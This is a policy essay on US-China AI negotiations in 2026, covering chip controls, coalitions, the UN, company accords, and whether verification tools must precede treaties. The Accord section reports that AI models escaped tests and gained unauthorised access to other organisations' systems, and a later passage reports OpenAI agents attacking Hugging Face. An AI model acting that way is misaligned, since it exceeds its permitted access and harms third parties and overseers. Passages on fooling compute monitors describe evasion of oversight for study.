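American and Chinese officials had one exchange on AI in September, as part of the trade consultations. It is unclear whether they held the next one in November. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered neither question and referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next exchange as planned for that month.

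The best guide to what China wanted from the meeting is Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state media. It cites a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries meant to take up specific problems in November. The article then suggests three:

- Defining a major risk and a serious loss of control, since the two countries cannot coordinate rules if they use these words differently.
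- Settling which incidents each must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a country that fails to report.
- Widening the discussion, with full participation by China and a hearing for more countries.

The list does not include checking compliance. The second item comes closest because it includes consequences for failing to report an incident, but a country would first have to learn that its rival had not reported one. Still, agreed definitions and a record of past incidents would help anyone who later had to write verifiable rules. The article argues that nobody will understand how the risks develop without a body of reported cases.

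Gilad Abiri writes in the Caixin article that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from reacting to accidents towards restricting development, but a rule that covers only release would still let companies train dangerous models and use them internally.

Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. He thought the federal government might move slowly and that California could build trust and institutions first. Many leading AI companies are based there, so its rules could reach much of the industry. But the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties, and California could not admit Chinese inspectors to a military data centre or relax export controls.

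### Chips as leverage and as a grievance

Advanced chips are probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing in return for accepting limits. They were a prominent issue before the May summit, when, according to Fudan University, debate centred on whether Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would travel with the American delegation. In November Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence.

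An offer of chips is useful in negotiations only while China cannot replace them. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. The United States therefore has a strong bargaining position that will weaken as China catches up. The lack of orders may also mean that Beijing already values permission to buy the H200 less than American officials assume, and would make real concessions only for access to better chips.

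The same controls make an agreement harder to reach. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened them again, including for chips rented abroad. Asia Times (2026) had described a consensus among Chinese commentators that Washington would keep adding restrictions and that these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. A government that expects controls to tighten whatever it promises has little reason to make concessions to get them lifted.

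American officials also have grievances. Before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. He insisted that this competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. He may be right, because a promise about who authorises an attack does not make either side fall behind in AI. But competition would almost certainly affect an agreement to limit development.

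Timing is also a problem, because the United States cannot easily take back chips once it has delivered them, whereas China could stop admitting inspectors in a day. More chips would also help China catch up faster during a pause, which in Gan's example shortens the time the leader has to respond to cheating. The United States could reduce both risks by releasing chips in stages, only to sites that inspectors may visit, and stopping deliveries if access stopped. But China would have to accept relying on a rival's goodwill for its supply, which is the situation it is trying to escape.

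### Coalitions without one or both powers

A group of willing states can begin without waiting for the most reluctant government. Members can agree on standards, practise inspecting one another, since a secret leaked to a friendly state would do less harm, and invite others to join when they are ready. President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the main recent attempt. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

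The main obstacle is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A country that limits its own companies cannot slow a race led by companies in other countries. Three large American companies did sign, which partly compensates because their promises apply to some of the most capable models in the world. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide how much testing it can do while staying competitive.

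A coalition could apply much more pressure if it included the countries that make the essential equipment. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could refuse to supply anyone who broke the coalition's rules, but all three depend heavily on American trade or military protection and would be unlikely to do so if the United States objected.

The United States is assembling a coalition for a different purpose. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about the agreement on 16 November, Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to drawing ideological lines or forming "closed and exclusive" circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China has been gathering partners too. Asia Times counted AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

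These groupings could help an eventual agreement spread, since each power could bring its partners into it. They could also become rival blocs, each with its own suppliers and standards. That would make verification much harder, because inspectors tracing a chip from the factory to a data centre would lose track of it wherever one bloc's records stopped.

### The United Nations

A United Nations treaty would have a legitimacy that a deal between two powers lacks, and it would give countries without frontier companies a say in rules they would also have to follow. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

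China's public position is closest to this route. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in November Mao replied by asking all parties to work together on both developing and governing AI. But China gives up little by supporting governance in general. Neither statement commits it to admitting inspectors or slowing its companies, and global rules that constrained the current leader would help China, which is in second place.

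Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States rejected global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning about innovation with Xi's call for human control. Trump also acknowledged in Shenzhen that AI has harmful elements that need careful management. His objection to global rules makes the kind of body Guterres wants unlikely, but it does not rule out a bilateral deal.

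The United Nations could not easily impose restrictions on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. General Assembly resolutions cannot oblige states to restrict their industries. The Security Council can impose obligations, as it did on Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China can each veto them. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, and both could decline to ratify, as they have with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which they signed.

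A year is also very short for an arms control negotiation. Diplomats needed more than two years for that treaty, even with much of the technical groundwork done. Governments might agree within a year on a short framework that sets out principles and leaves the technical limits to a body that could update them. An agreement with detailed inspection rights would probably take longer, unless the two powers arrived with a draft of their own.

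### From company promises to law

Companies can move faster than diplomats, since they can change their own training schedules without a treaty. Trump prefers this route, at least if it stops at promises. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document described in Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the Accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

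1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
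4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The clause about hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents.

The Accord provides for checking, but the results go to the company's own board. No competitor or government, domestic or foreign, has a right to see them. Nothing in the four layers limits compute, capability or speed, so an auditor might find that a company's controls were working perfectly while it trained models as fast as it could. The arrangement could still be useful later, because companies that keep good records and are used to outside auditors would be easier to bring under a law and eventually to inspect.

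The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

Amodei's plan, published earlier in September, aims further. He proposes three steps:

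1. Each frontier company hosts outside evaluators, as Anthropic already does. Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any commitment to go slower. If evaluators can confirm that one company is keeping its commitment, competitors risk less by making the same one. Companies that had shown this to work could then offer a foreign government evidence that such commitments can be verified. He adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

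The second step faces legal obstacles, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Competition law usually forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce or how fast they will improve, so an agreement to slow down could look like a cartel whatever its motive. Governments would have to grant an exemption or impose the limit themselves. A president who wants companies to police themselves might accept an exemption more readily than a mandate, but an exemption alone would not stop a company from leaving the agreement when it saw an advantage.

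Beijing is likely to notice that the third step is meant to preserve the American lead. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". This may reassure American politicians, but Chinese officials would be joining an arrangement that their competitors had designed and that kept China behind. Salib's objection that China will not accept permanent second place therefore applies to Amodei's plan too. Amodei also wants democracies to coordinate first, and if they wrote the rules before approaching China, their bloc would resemble the closed circles to which Mao objected.

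Amodei is also asking for less than the advocates of a halt. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, while training and technical progress continue. Pacing is probably easier to accept than a ban, but harder to check, because "enough time" is a matter of judgement.

### What the texts require

None of the documents and statements from late 2026 is a treaty, and none sets a limit on frontier AI development that a government could enforce.

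| Text | Whom it binds | Limit on development | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China understandings, September | The two governments, politically, to talk and open a channel | None | None |
| Statements in Shenzhen, November | Nobody clearly, as there is no shared text | None, though human control would restrict military use | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies, voluntarily | None | Auditors who report to each company's board |
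| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies, voluntarily | No common limit | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Guterres's call, 23 November | Nobody | Left to the future framework | Independent oversight, if states agree |
| Amodei's plan, September | Anthropic, by its own promise, to the first step | Slower progress, in the later steps | Evaluators inside companies |

Governments have started on the easiest part of MIRI's gradual route to an agreement, since the incident channel might grow into the secure link between senior officials that MIRI wants. The September understandings include neither the chip tracking nor the advance notice of training runs in that route. Advance notice might be the most useful next request, because it would need no inspectors, reveal little about methods, and give each side a declaration to compare with its own intelligence.

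Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires in January, which will leave them less time for AI.

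## Must the technology be ready before the diplomacy?

The understandings that Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 set no limit on AI development, so neither side has much to verify. An agreement with limits would be different, and people who want one disagree about where to begin. Some think that engineers must build and test the means of checking before diplomats can rely on them. This technology-first argument has four premises:

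1. Rivals will not accept limits they cannot check.
2. Nobody can yet check the limits that matter most without exposing secrets.
3. The tools that would solve this problem take years to build and test.
4. The political chance for an agreement may come suddenly and pass quickly.

If all four are true, the engineering has to start before any leader asks for it. This conclusion is more modest than the argument's name suggests, because it gives diplomats no reason to wait until the technology is ready.

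### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The best-known call for this work is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories warn that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They think that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore want the US government to back joint work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need.

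The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) made this clear on the day of the statement, but a CNN report on ABC7 New York, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The statement also does not mention China, propose a limit, describe the tools or commit any company to using them.

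At launch the letter had 1,134 signatures, and the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, later counted more than 1,300. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was missing.

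The companies are interested in government help because, according to experts cited by Fortune (2026), a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. They therefore want someone neutral to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at once. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to urgently build the capacity for verifiable coordination, but added, "Maybe we never need to use it." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

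Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the statement but thought it far too soft. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control, and he doubts that security measures and oversight could contain AI that improves itself. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress pointed out that the signatories didn't specify any measures or offer evidence that would convince lawmakers. A reader of thezvi's article doubted that the United States would let international bodies make important decisions about a military technology, and Trump's rejection of global AI rules in November suggests the reader was right.

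The soft wording probably helped attract signatures, because people could support preparation without agreeing on how great the danger is. The statement is therefore better evidence that many insiders want the option of a slowdown than that they would choose one.

### Three versions of the argument

The strictest view is that no agreement on frontier AI is possible without new tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, comes close to this view. It says that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. If systems for this verification existed, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause when other leading developers verifiably did so too.

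In a second version, better tools widen the range of agreements that states can make. Harack and colleagues found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, and some of these with existing hardware. They also found that investment now would make other agreements politically possible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists plans that technical tools would "unlock" for policymakers, from a sudden, coordinated slowdown to treaties that let companies keep building with less risk.

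The third and weakest version is that early work saves time. Governments could begin with inspectors, but if engineers started work only after the agreement was signed, the better tools would arrive years later. Scher and Thiergart therefore separate methods that governments could set up quickly, given the political will, from those that need long preparation. Baker argues for setting up an incomplete system early for the same reason.

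If the engineering goes badly, there would be no agreement under the strict version, and an official who believed that version might reasonably postpone negotiations. Under the other two, governments could still negotiate but would get a narrower agreement or a slower start.

### Rivals do sign agreements they cannot check

Taken literally, the first premise is false. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors, and had earlier paused nuclear testing for almost three years based on promises. But the Soviet Union secretly violated the convention and eventually resumed testing. States can obtain unverified promises fairly easily, but relying on them is dangerous.

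The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a better example for people who doubt the premise, since it had no inspectors and still ended most atmospheric testing. It worked partly because it covered mainly the explosions that each side could detect from outside. This fits the second version of the argument, in which the means of detection affect how much an agreement can cover but not whether one is possible.

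The premise is probably more accurate for strict limits on frontier AI than for biological weapons, which the United States gave up before it signed the convention. A government that expects a small secret lead in AI to decide a war will demand much more assurance that its rivals are complying. Even so, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, claim only that verification is "often necessary" before rivals will enter an agreement.

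Less ambitious agreements need less checking. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that some AI agreements closely resemble older ones on sharing sensitive information or dual-use resources, and are about as easy to verify. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China would each advance safety separately, because binding agreements with real force were probably not yet possible. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers an agreement to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. Such a deal would still need chip inventories and monitoring, although a state would gain less by breaking it than by breaking a cap.

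Daley also warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. If Salib is right that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, even perfect verification would not change its answer. China could confirm that the United States was complying and still dislike the terms.

### Inspectors instead of instruments

Choussat and Khoja reject the second premise, or at least its importance. They think that tools able to protect secrets and withstand a hostile state "would be nice", but that inspectors with broad access to AI companies could enforce a slowdown without any new inventions. The years gained could then be used to develop better tools. In their sequence, political will comes first, then inspectors, then advanced technology.

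Other researchers partly agree. MIRI repeated in March 2026 that inspectors could start work almost immediately. Scher and colleagues believed their 2025 draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, though advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

Choussat and Khoja argue that if inspectors could count nuclear warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted covered warheads without learning how they worked, while an inspector reading an AI company's work logs would see the design. A tool that proves how much training took place without showing how the company did it would be closer to the New START method, but engineers have not finished building one.

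*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives another reason to prefer instruments. A person may remember anything they see, whereas both sides can examine a computer program line by line and confirm that it keeps and sends only the necessary information. OpenMined, a non-profit, has already demonstrated something similar with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. The three organisations inspected the same code and then ran it on private data without revealing the data to one another. Their method depends on secure hardware such as the confidential computing in recent Nvidia chips. Harack considers that hardware good enough for commercial models, but would not trust it against a determined attack by the United States or China, the two countries that an agreement most needs to reassure.

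Scher and Thiergart combine human inspectors with monitoring instruments. A monitor that recognises training from power use or network traffic is easy to fool if engineers build it from laboratory data. Inspectors could instead read a data centre's code for a short time while instruments recorded what its permitted work looked like. The monitor could then compare later activity with the recording, and inspectors would need to read code again only when the activity changed or the owner introduced a new kind of work. Reading the code would also help to prevent the trick in Kimpson's experiment, where secret training during the recording led the monitor to treat such training as permitted. To protect the owner's secrets, inspectors might have to live at the site for a time with little contact with home.

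The second premise therefore depends on the words "without exposing secrets". Inspectors could check a good deal today, and the dispute is over whether governments would accept the loss of secrecy. After a disaster they might, and then Choussat and Khoja would probably be right that inspectors could start before the technology is ready. A government that was only moderately worried would be more likely to refuse. Better instruments could make an agreement acceptable to such a government before a disaster happened.

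### How long the tools would take

Fist and colleagues write that no AI verification technology is mature, and that barely 50 people worldwide work on it "by some optimistic measures". The table shows when the tools might be ready if serious work started in January 2027. The last estimate is from Harack and colleagues, and the others are from Scher and Thiergart.

| Tool | Estimated time | Ready |
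|---|---|---|
| Monitor based on recordings of inspected work | Under two years, then months or years to mass-produce sensors | Prototype by the end of 2028 |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | 1–3 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| New, more secure chips in most data centres | 2–5 years | 2029 to 2032 |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least two years, plus mass production | After the start of 2029 |
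| System for checking what data centres compute | About five years | 2032 |

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in 2024, and all are rough. The two researchers are also unsure whether anyone can make a chip that runs models well but is useless for training, especially since new training methods might be designed around its limits.

One objection is that the work looks slow because nobody important has asked for it. American spending on seismology, for example, rose sharply only after negotiations on a test ban began, and industry found replacements for CFCs faster once the Montreal Protocol had created a market for them. Engineers also need governments to tell them what to build. Amodo says that some of its tools could check several rules but others would work for only one, and it asks companies and governments which claims matter most.

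These examples support asking for the technology early more than waiting for it. The seismology programme produced its most useful results after negotiators had left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. Political demand can bring in money and engineers, but it cannot quickly replace millions of chips or make one government trust another's hardware.

Demand for the technology could come from customers as well as from a treaty. Companies developed confidential computing for business customers, and Harack expects more users to want proof of which model they are using and what happens to their data. These customers would pay for much of the basic technology. They are less likely to pay for protection against sabotage by a superpower, so Fist and colleagues want DARPA, the US defence research agency, to fund complete prototypes, as its predecessor did with Project Vela.

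The first stage should not be very expensive. Fist and colleagues estimate that one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. A charity or a few AI companies could pay for that without waiting for Congress.

### Whether the opening will be sudden

Events in 2026 make the fourth premise plausible. The employees published their statement within days of learning that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two months later, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and six American companies had signed the White House Accord. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it too slow. Choussat and Khoja expect that mass unemployment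 or the spread of dangerous weapons could quickly make politicians want a slowdown.

Financial pressure could end that interest just as quickly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI construction as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to AI. A president might support a slowdown after an accident, then abandon it if share prices fell.

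When leaders want an agreement before the tools to verify it are good enough, they may settle for a narrower one. After the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators of the Limited Test Ban Treaty did not wait for better seismology, and they left most underground tests out of the ban. Seismology was not the only reason for that exception, but better seismic evidence might have weakened the case for it.

Openings can also last longer. In the late 1980s American and Soviet specialists had time to arrange a joint experiment at each other's nuclear test sites. Nobody can know in advance which kind AI will produce, but early preparation makes sense in either case. If the opening comes late or never, funders lose fairly little money, whereas if it comes soon and nobody has prepared, governments may have to settle for a weak agreement. Fist and colleagues favour preparation for this reason, even though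 they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm.

### When "not ready" becomes an excuse

Every verification method will miss something, so an opponent of an agreement can always ask for one more improvement. Daley points out that scientists can estimate how much cheating an instrument will miss, but politicians must decide how much to tolerate. Opponents of a full nuclear test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to hiding a test in a large cavity, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Daley expects similar "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements" in talks on AI.

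The transparency-security trade-off can make this worse. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see. Inspectors then know less about whether it is complying, and opponents in the other country use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley concludes that a better monitor can leave less room for agreement. An AI system that can detect secret training from power use and chip deliveries may also reveal a company's research schedule or how fast a country could expand its computing. A rival could even store today's data and analyse it with stronger AI years later. The second version of the technology-first argument therefore needs a qualification. Tools make more agreements possible when they give the same assurance while revealing less, but a tool that only detects more may frighten the state that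 has to accept it.

AI companies could also benefit from waiting. Anthropic has said that it would probably pause if a trustworthy system existed, but until then it can keep improving and selling its models. However, it has also promised that its research institute will help build such systems, and it endorsed a request for government support. A company that only wanted an excuse not to pause would have little reason to do either.

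Daley proposes that both sides agree on the tests before anyone sees the results. They would decide what resources a hypothetical cheater has, disclose who funds the research, let independent teams repeat it, and publish the range of error. Experts whom both governments trust would handle the most sensitive tests. Politicians would still argue about acceptable risk, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical requirement whenever an agreement was near. Governments could also start with chip registers and incident reports, so that unfinished tools would delay only the rules that need them.

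### The case that both will come too late

Anthropic doubts that there is time to follow the usual path of arms control. *When AI builds itself* cites the INF Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but notes that the infrastructure and trust behind such systems took decades to develop. "We don't have that long," the company writes. It adds that somebody would have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

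Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, argues that even this understates the difficulty. The article appeared on the Council on Foreign Relations website, but the views are Goldstein's own. Goldstein draws four obstacles from Anthropic's essay: time is short, AI is a poor fit for earlier models of arms control, every serious developer must be checked, and chipmakers must be involved. Goldstein adds a fifth, perhaps the greatest, which is that China is unlikely to cooperate. Anthropic does not name China in its discussion of a pause.

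Parts of this case are weaker than they look. Anthropic calls training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. That is true of a forbidden run inside a data centre full of permitted work, but much less true of a very large secret site, because its power use and cooling are difficult to hide. The chip industry can help as well as hinder, because governments need the cooperation of only a few manufacturers to track most new chips.

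It is harder to dismiss Goldstein's view that Beijing's interest in safeguards comes largely from a wish to reduce the American lead. Since that critique appeared in June, Xi has agreed to the AI dialogue, and Chinese and Western scholars have written together about verification, so some cooperation is possible. But neither China nor the United States has agreed to limit its own AI development.

The timetable may be the sceptics' best evidence. Lifland and colleagues think AI that can replace the best human research teams will probably arrive in 2027. Most of the tools in the table would not be ready before 2028 or 2029, even if serious work began next month. Diplomacy is slow too, as the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty showed. If the forecast is right, a sophisticated system and a detailed treaty would both arrive after the AI they were meant to restrict.

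Some measures could be ready much sooner. Inspectors can count chips now, governments can exchange registers, and engineers might demonstrate recording equipment within months. Fist and colleagues expect that if governments make a deal before the tools exist, intelligence agencies will have to do much of the checking with satellites, spies and records of chip sales. They want American agencies to start improving their intelligence on foreign data centres now. An early agreement would therefore have to rely on fairly crude methods, and leaders would have to be worried enough to accept that those methods could miss violations.

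Even a short delay could help if engineers used it well. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued before the September summit that efforts to control AI are shorter of time than of chips, energy or money, and that the United States and China could begin to create that time together. The summit produced a dialogue but no slowdown. Goldstein's critique still ends by favoring a collective effort, despite steep odds, over leaving the industry's leaders passive.

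The forecasts could also be wrong. Anthropic considers a future in which limits in the technology or in the supply of chips and power stall progress. It thinks this is unlikely, but such a delay would give governments the most time to prepare.

### What readiness would require

A tool is ready for an agreement only when both governments know what it must be able to verify. "No dangerous training" is too vague, so negotiators would have to settle how large a hidden training run the system must detect, how reliably, and how quickly. They would also need a rule for adding up work spread over several sites, and a date for lowering the compute threshold as training methods improve. Shih and colleagues therefore begin by turning broad goals into concrete claims, then consider checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

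The next requirement is that skilled people have tried hard to cheat. Fist and colleagues propose a competition in which companies and national AI institutes each receive a small cluster of chips, drawing less than a megawatt. The teams would sign mock agreements on how to use the chips, then win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for proving that another team had broken them. This would test a complete system rather than a single sensor, and would reward the kind of attack that exposed weaknesses in the power monitors. Intelligence services would also have to take part at some stage, because an agreement has to withstand cheating by governments.

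Somebody then has to install the equipment. Fist and colleagues want a pilot data centre to test whether all the parts work together at an acceptable cost. Scher and Thiergart suggest cheaper preparations, such as tracking chips when their owners resell them and offering tax incentives to small owners who move their chips into large data centres. They also advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where admitting foreign inspectors would be much harder. A government that ignores this advice may unintentionally make a later agreement more difficult.

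Inspectors also need time to learn what normal work at an AI company looks like, how to follow up on an alarm, and how to question an engineer without collecting unrelated secrets. The IAEA was able to send a team to Iraq within weeks in 1991 because it already employed trained inspectors. An AI inspectorate could recruit from the evaluators now working inside companies, but there are still very few of them.

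Finally, both sides have to trust the tools, which is difficult if only one side built them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects that American institutions set the standards by which American companies call their own models safe. Dong prefers evidence that does not depend on trusting those institutions, such as cryptographic proofs and tests that others can repeat. An inspection device designed entirely in the United States or China would meet the same objection in the other country.

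American politics could add to the problem. Fist and colleagues wanted the Commerce Department's AI centre, then called CAISI, to help lead a consortium on verification. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that White House influence had raised concerns about the centre's independence, because its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Chinese engineers would probably be wary of equipment approved by a body so close to the president.

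Joint research might overcome some of this distrust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities for sabotage. They concluded that research on verification and shared protocols was among the more suitable subjects. For example, neither side would learn much about training a better model by working on a device that records network traffic.

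A device that works only while its design is secret would be a poor basis for a treaty, even though sharing the design helps a potential cheat to study it. The two sides could publish the design and keep some tests private. Harack notes that an inspecting country may have to hide its exact test questions anyway, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass.

The Institute for Progress recommends using the new US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Daley's model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions for two decades before governments negotiated a full test ban. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or separate national ones that follow the same plan. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a publicly released model and ordinary chips, so that an equipment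 failure would expose neither side's secrets.
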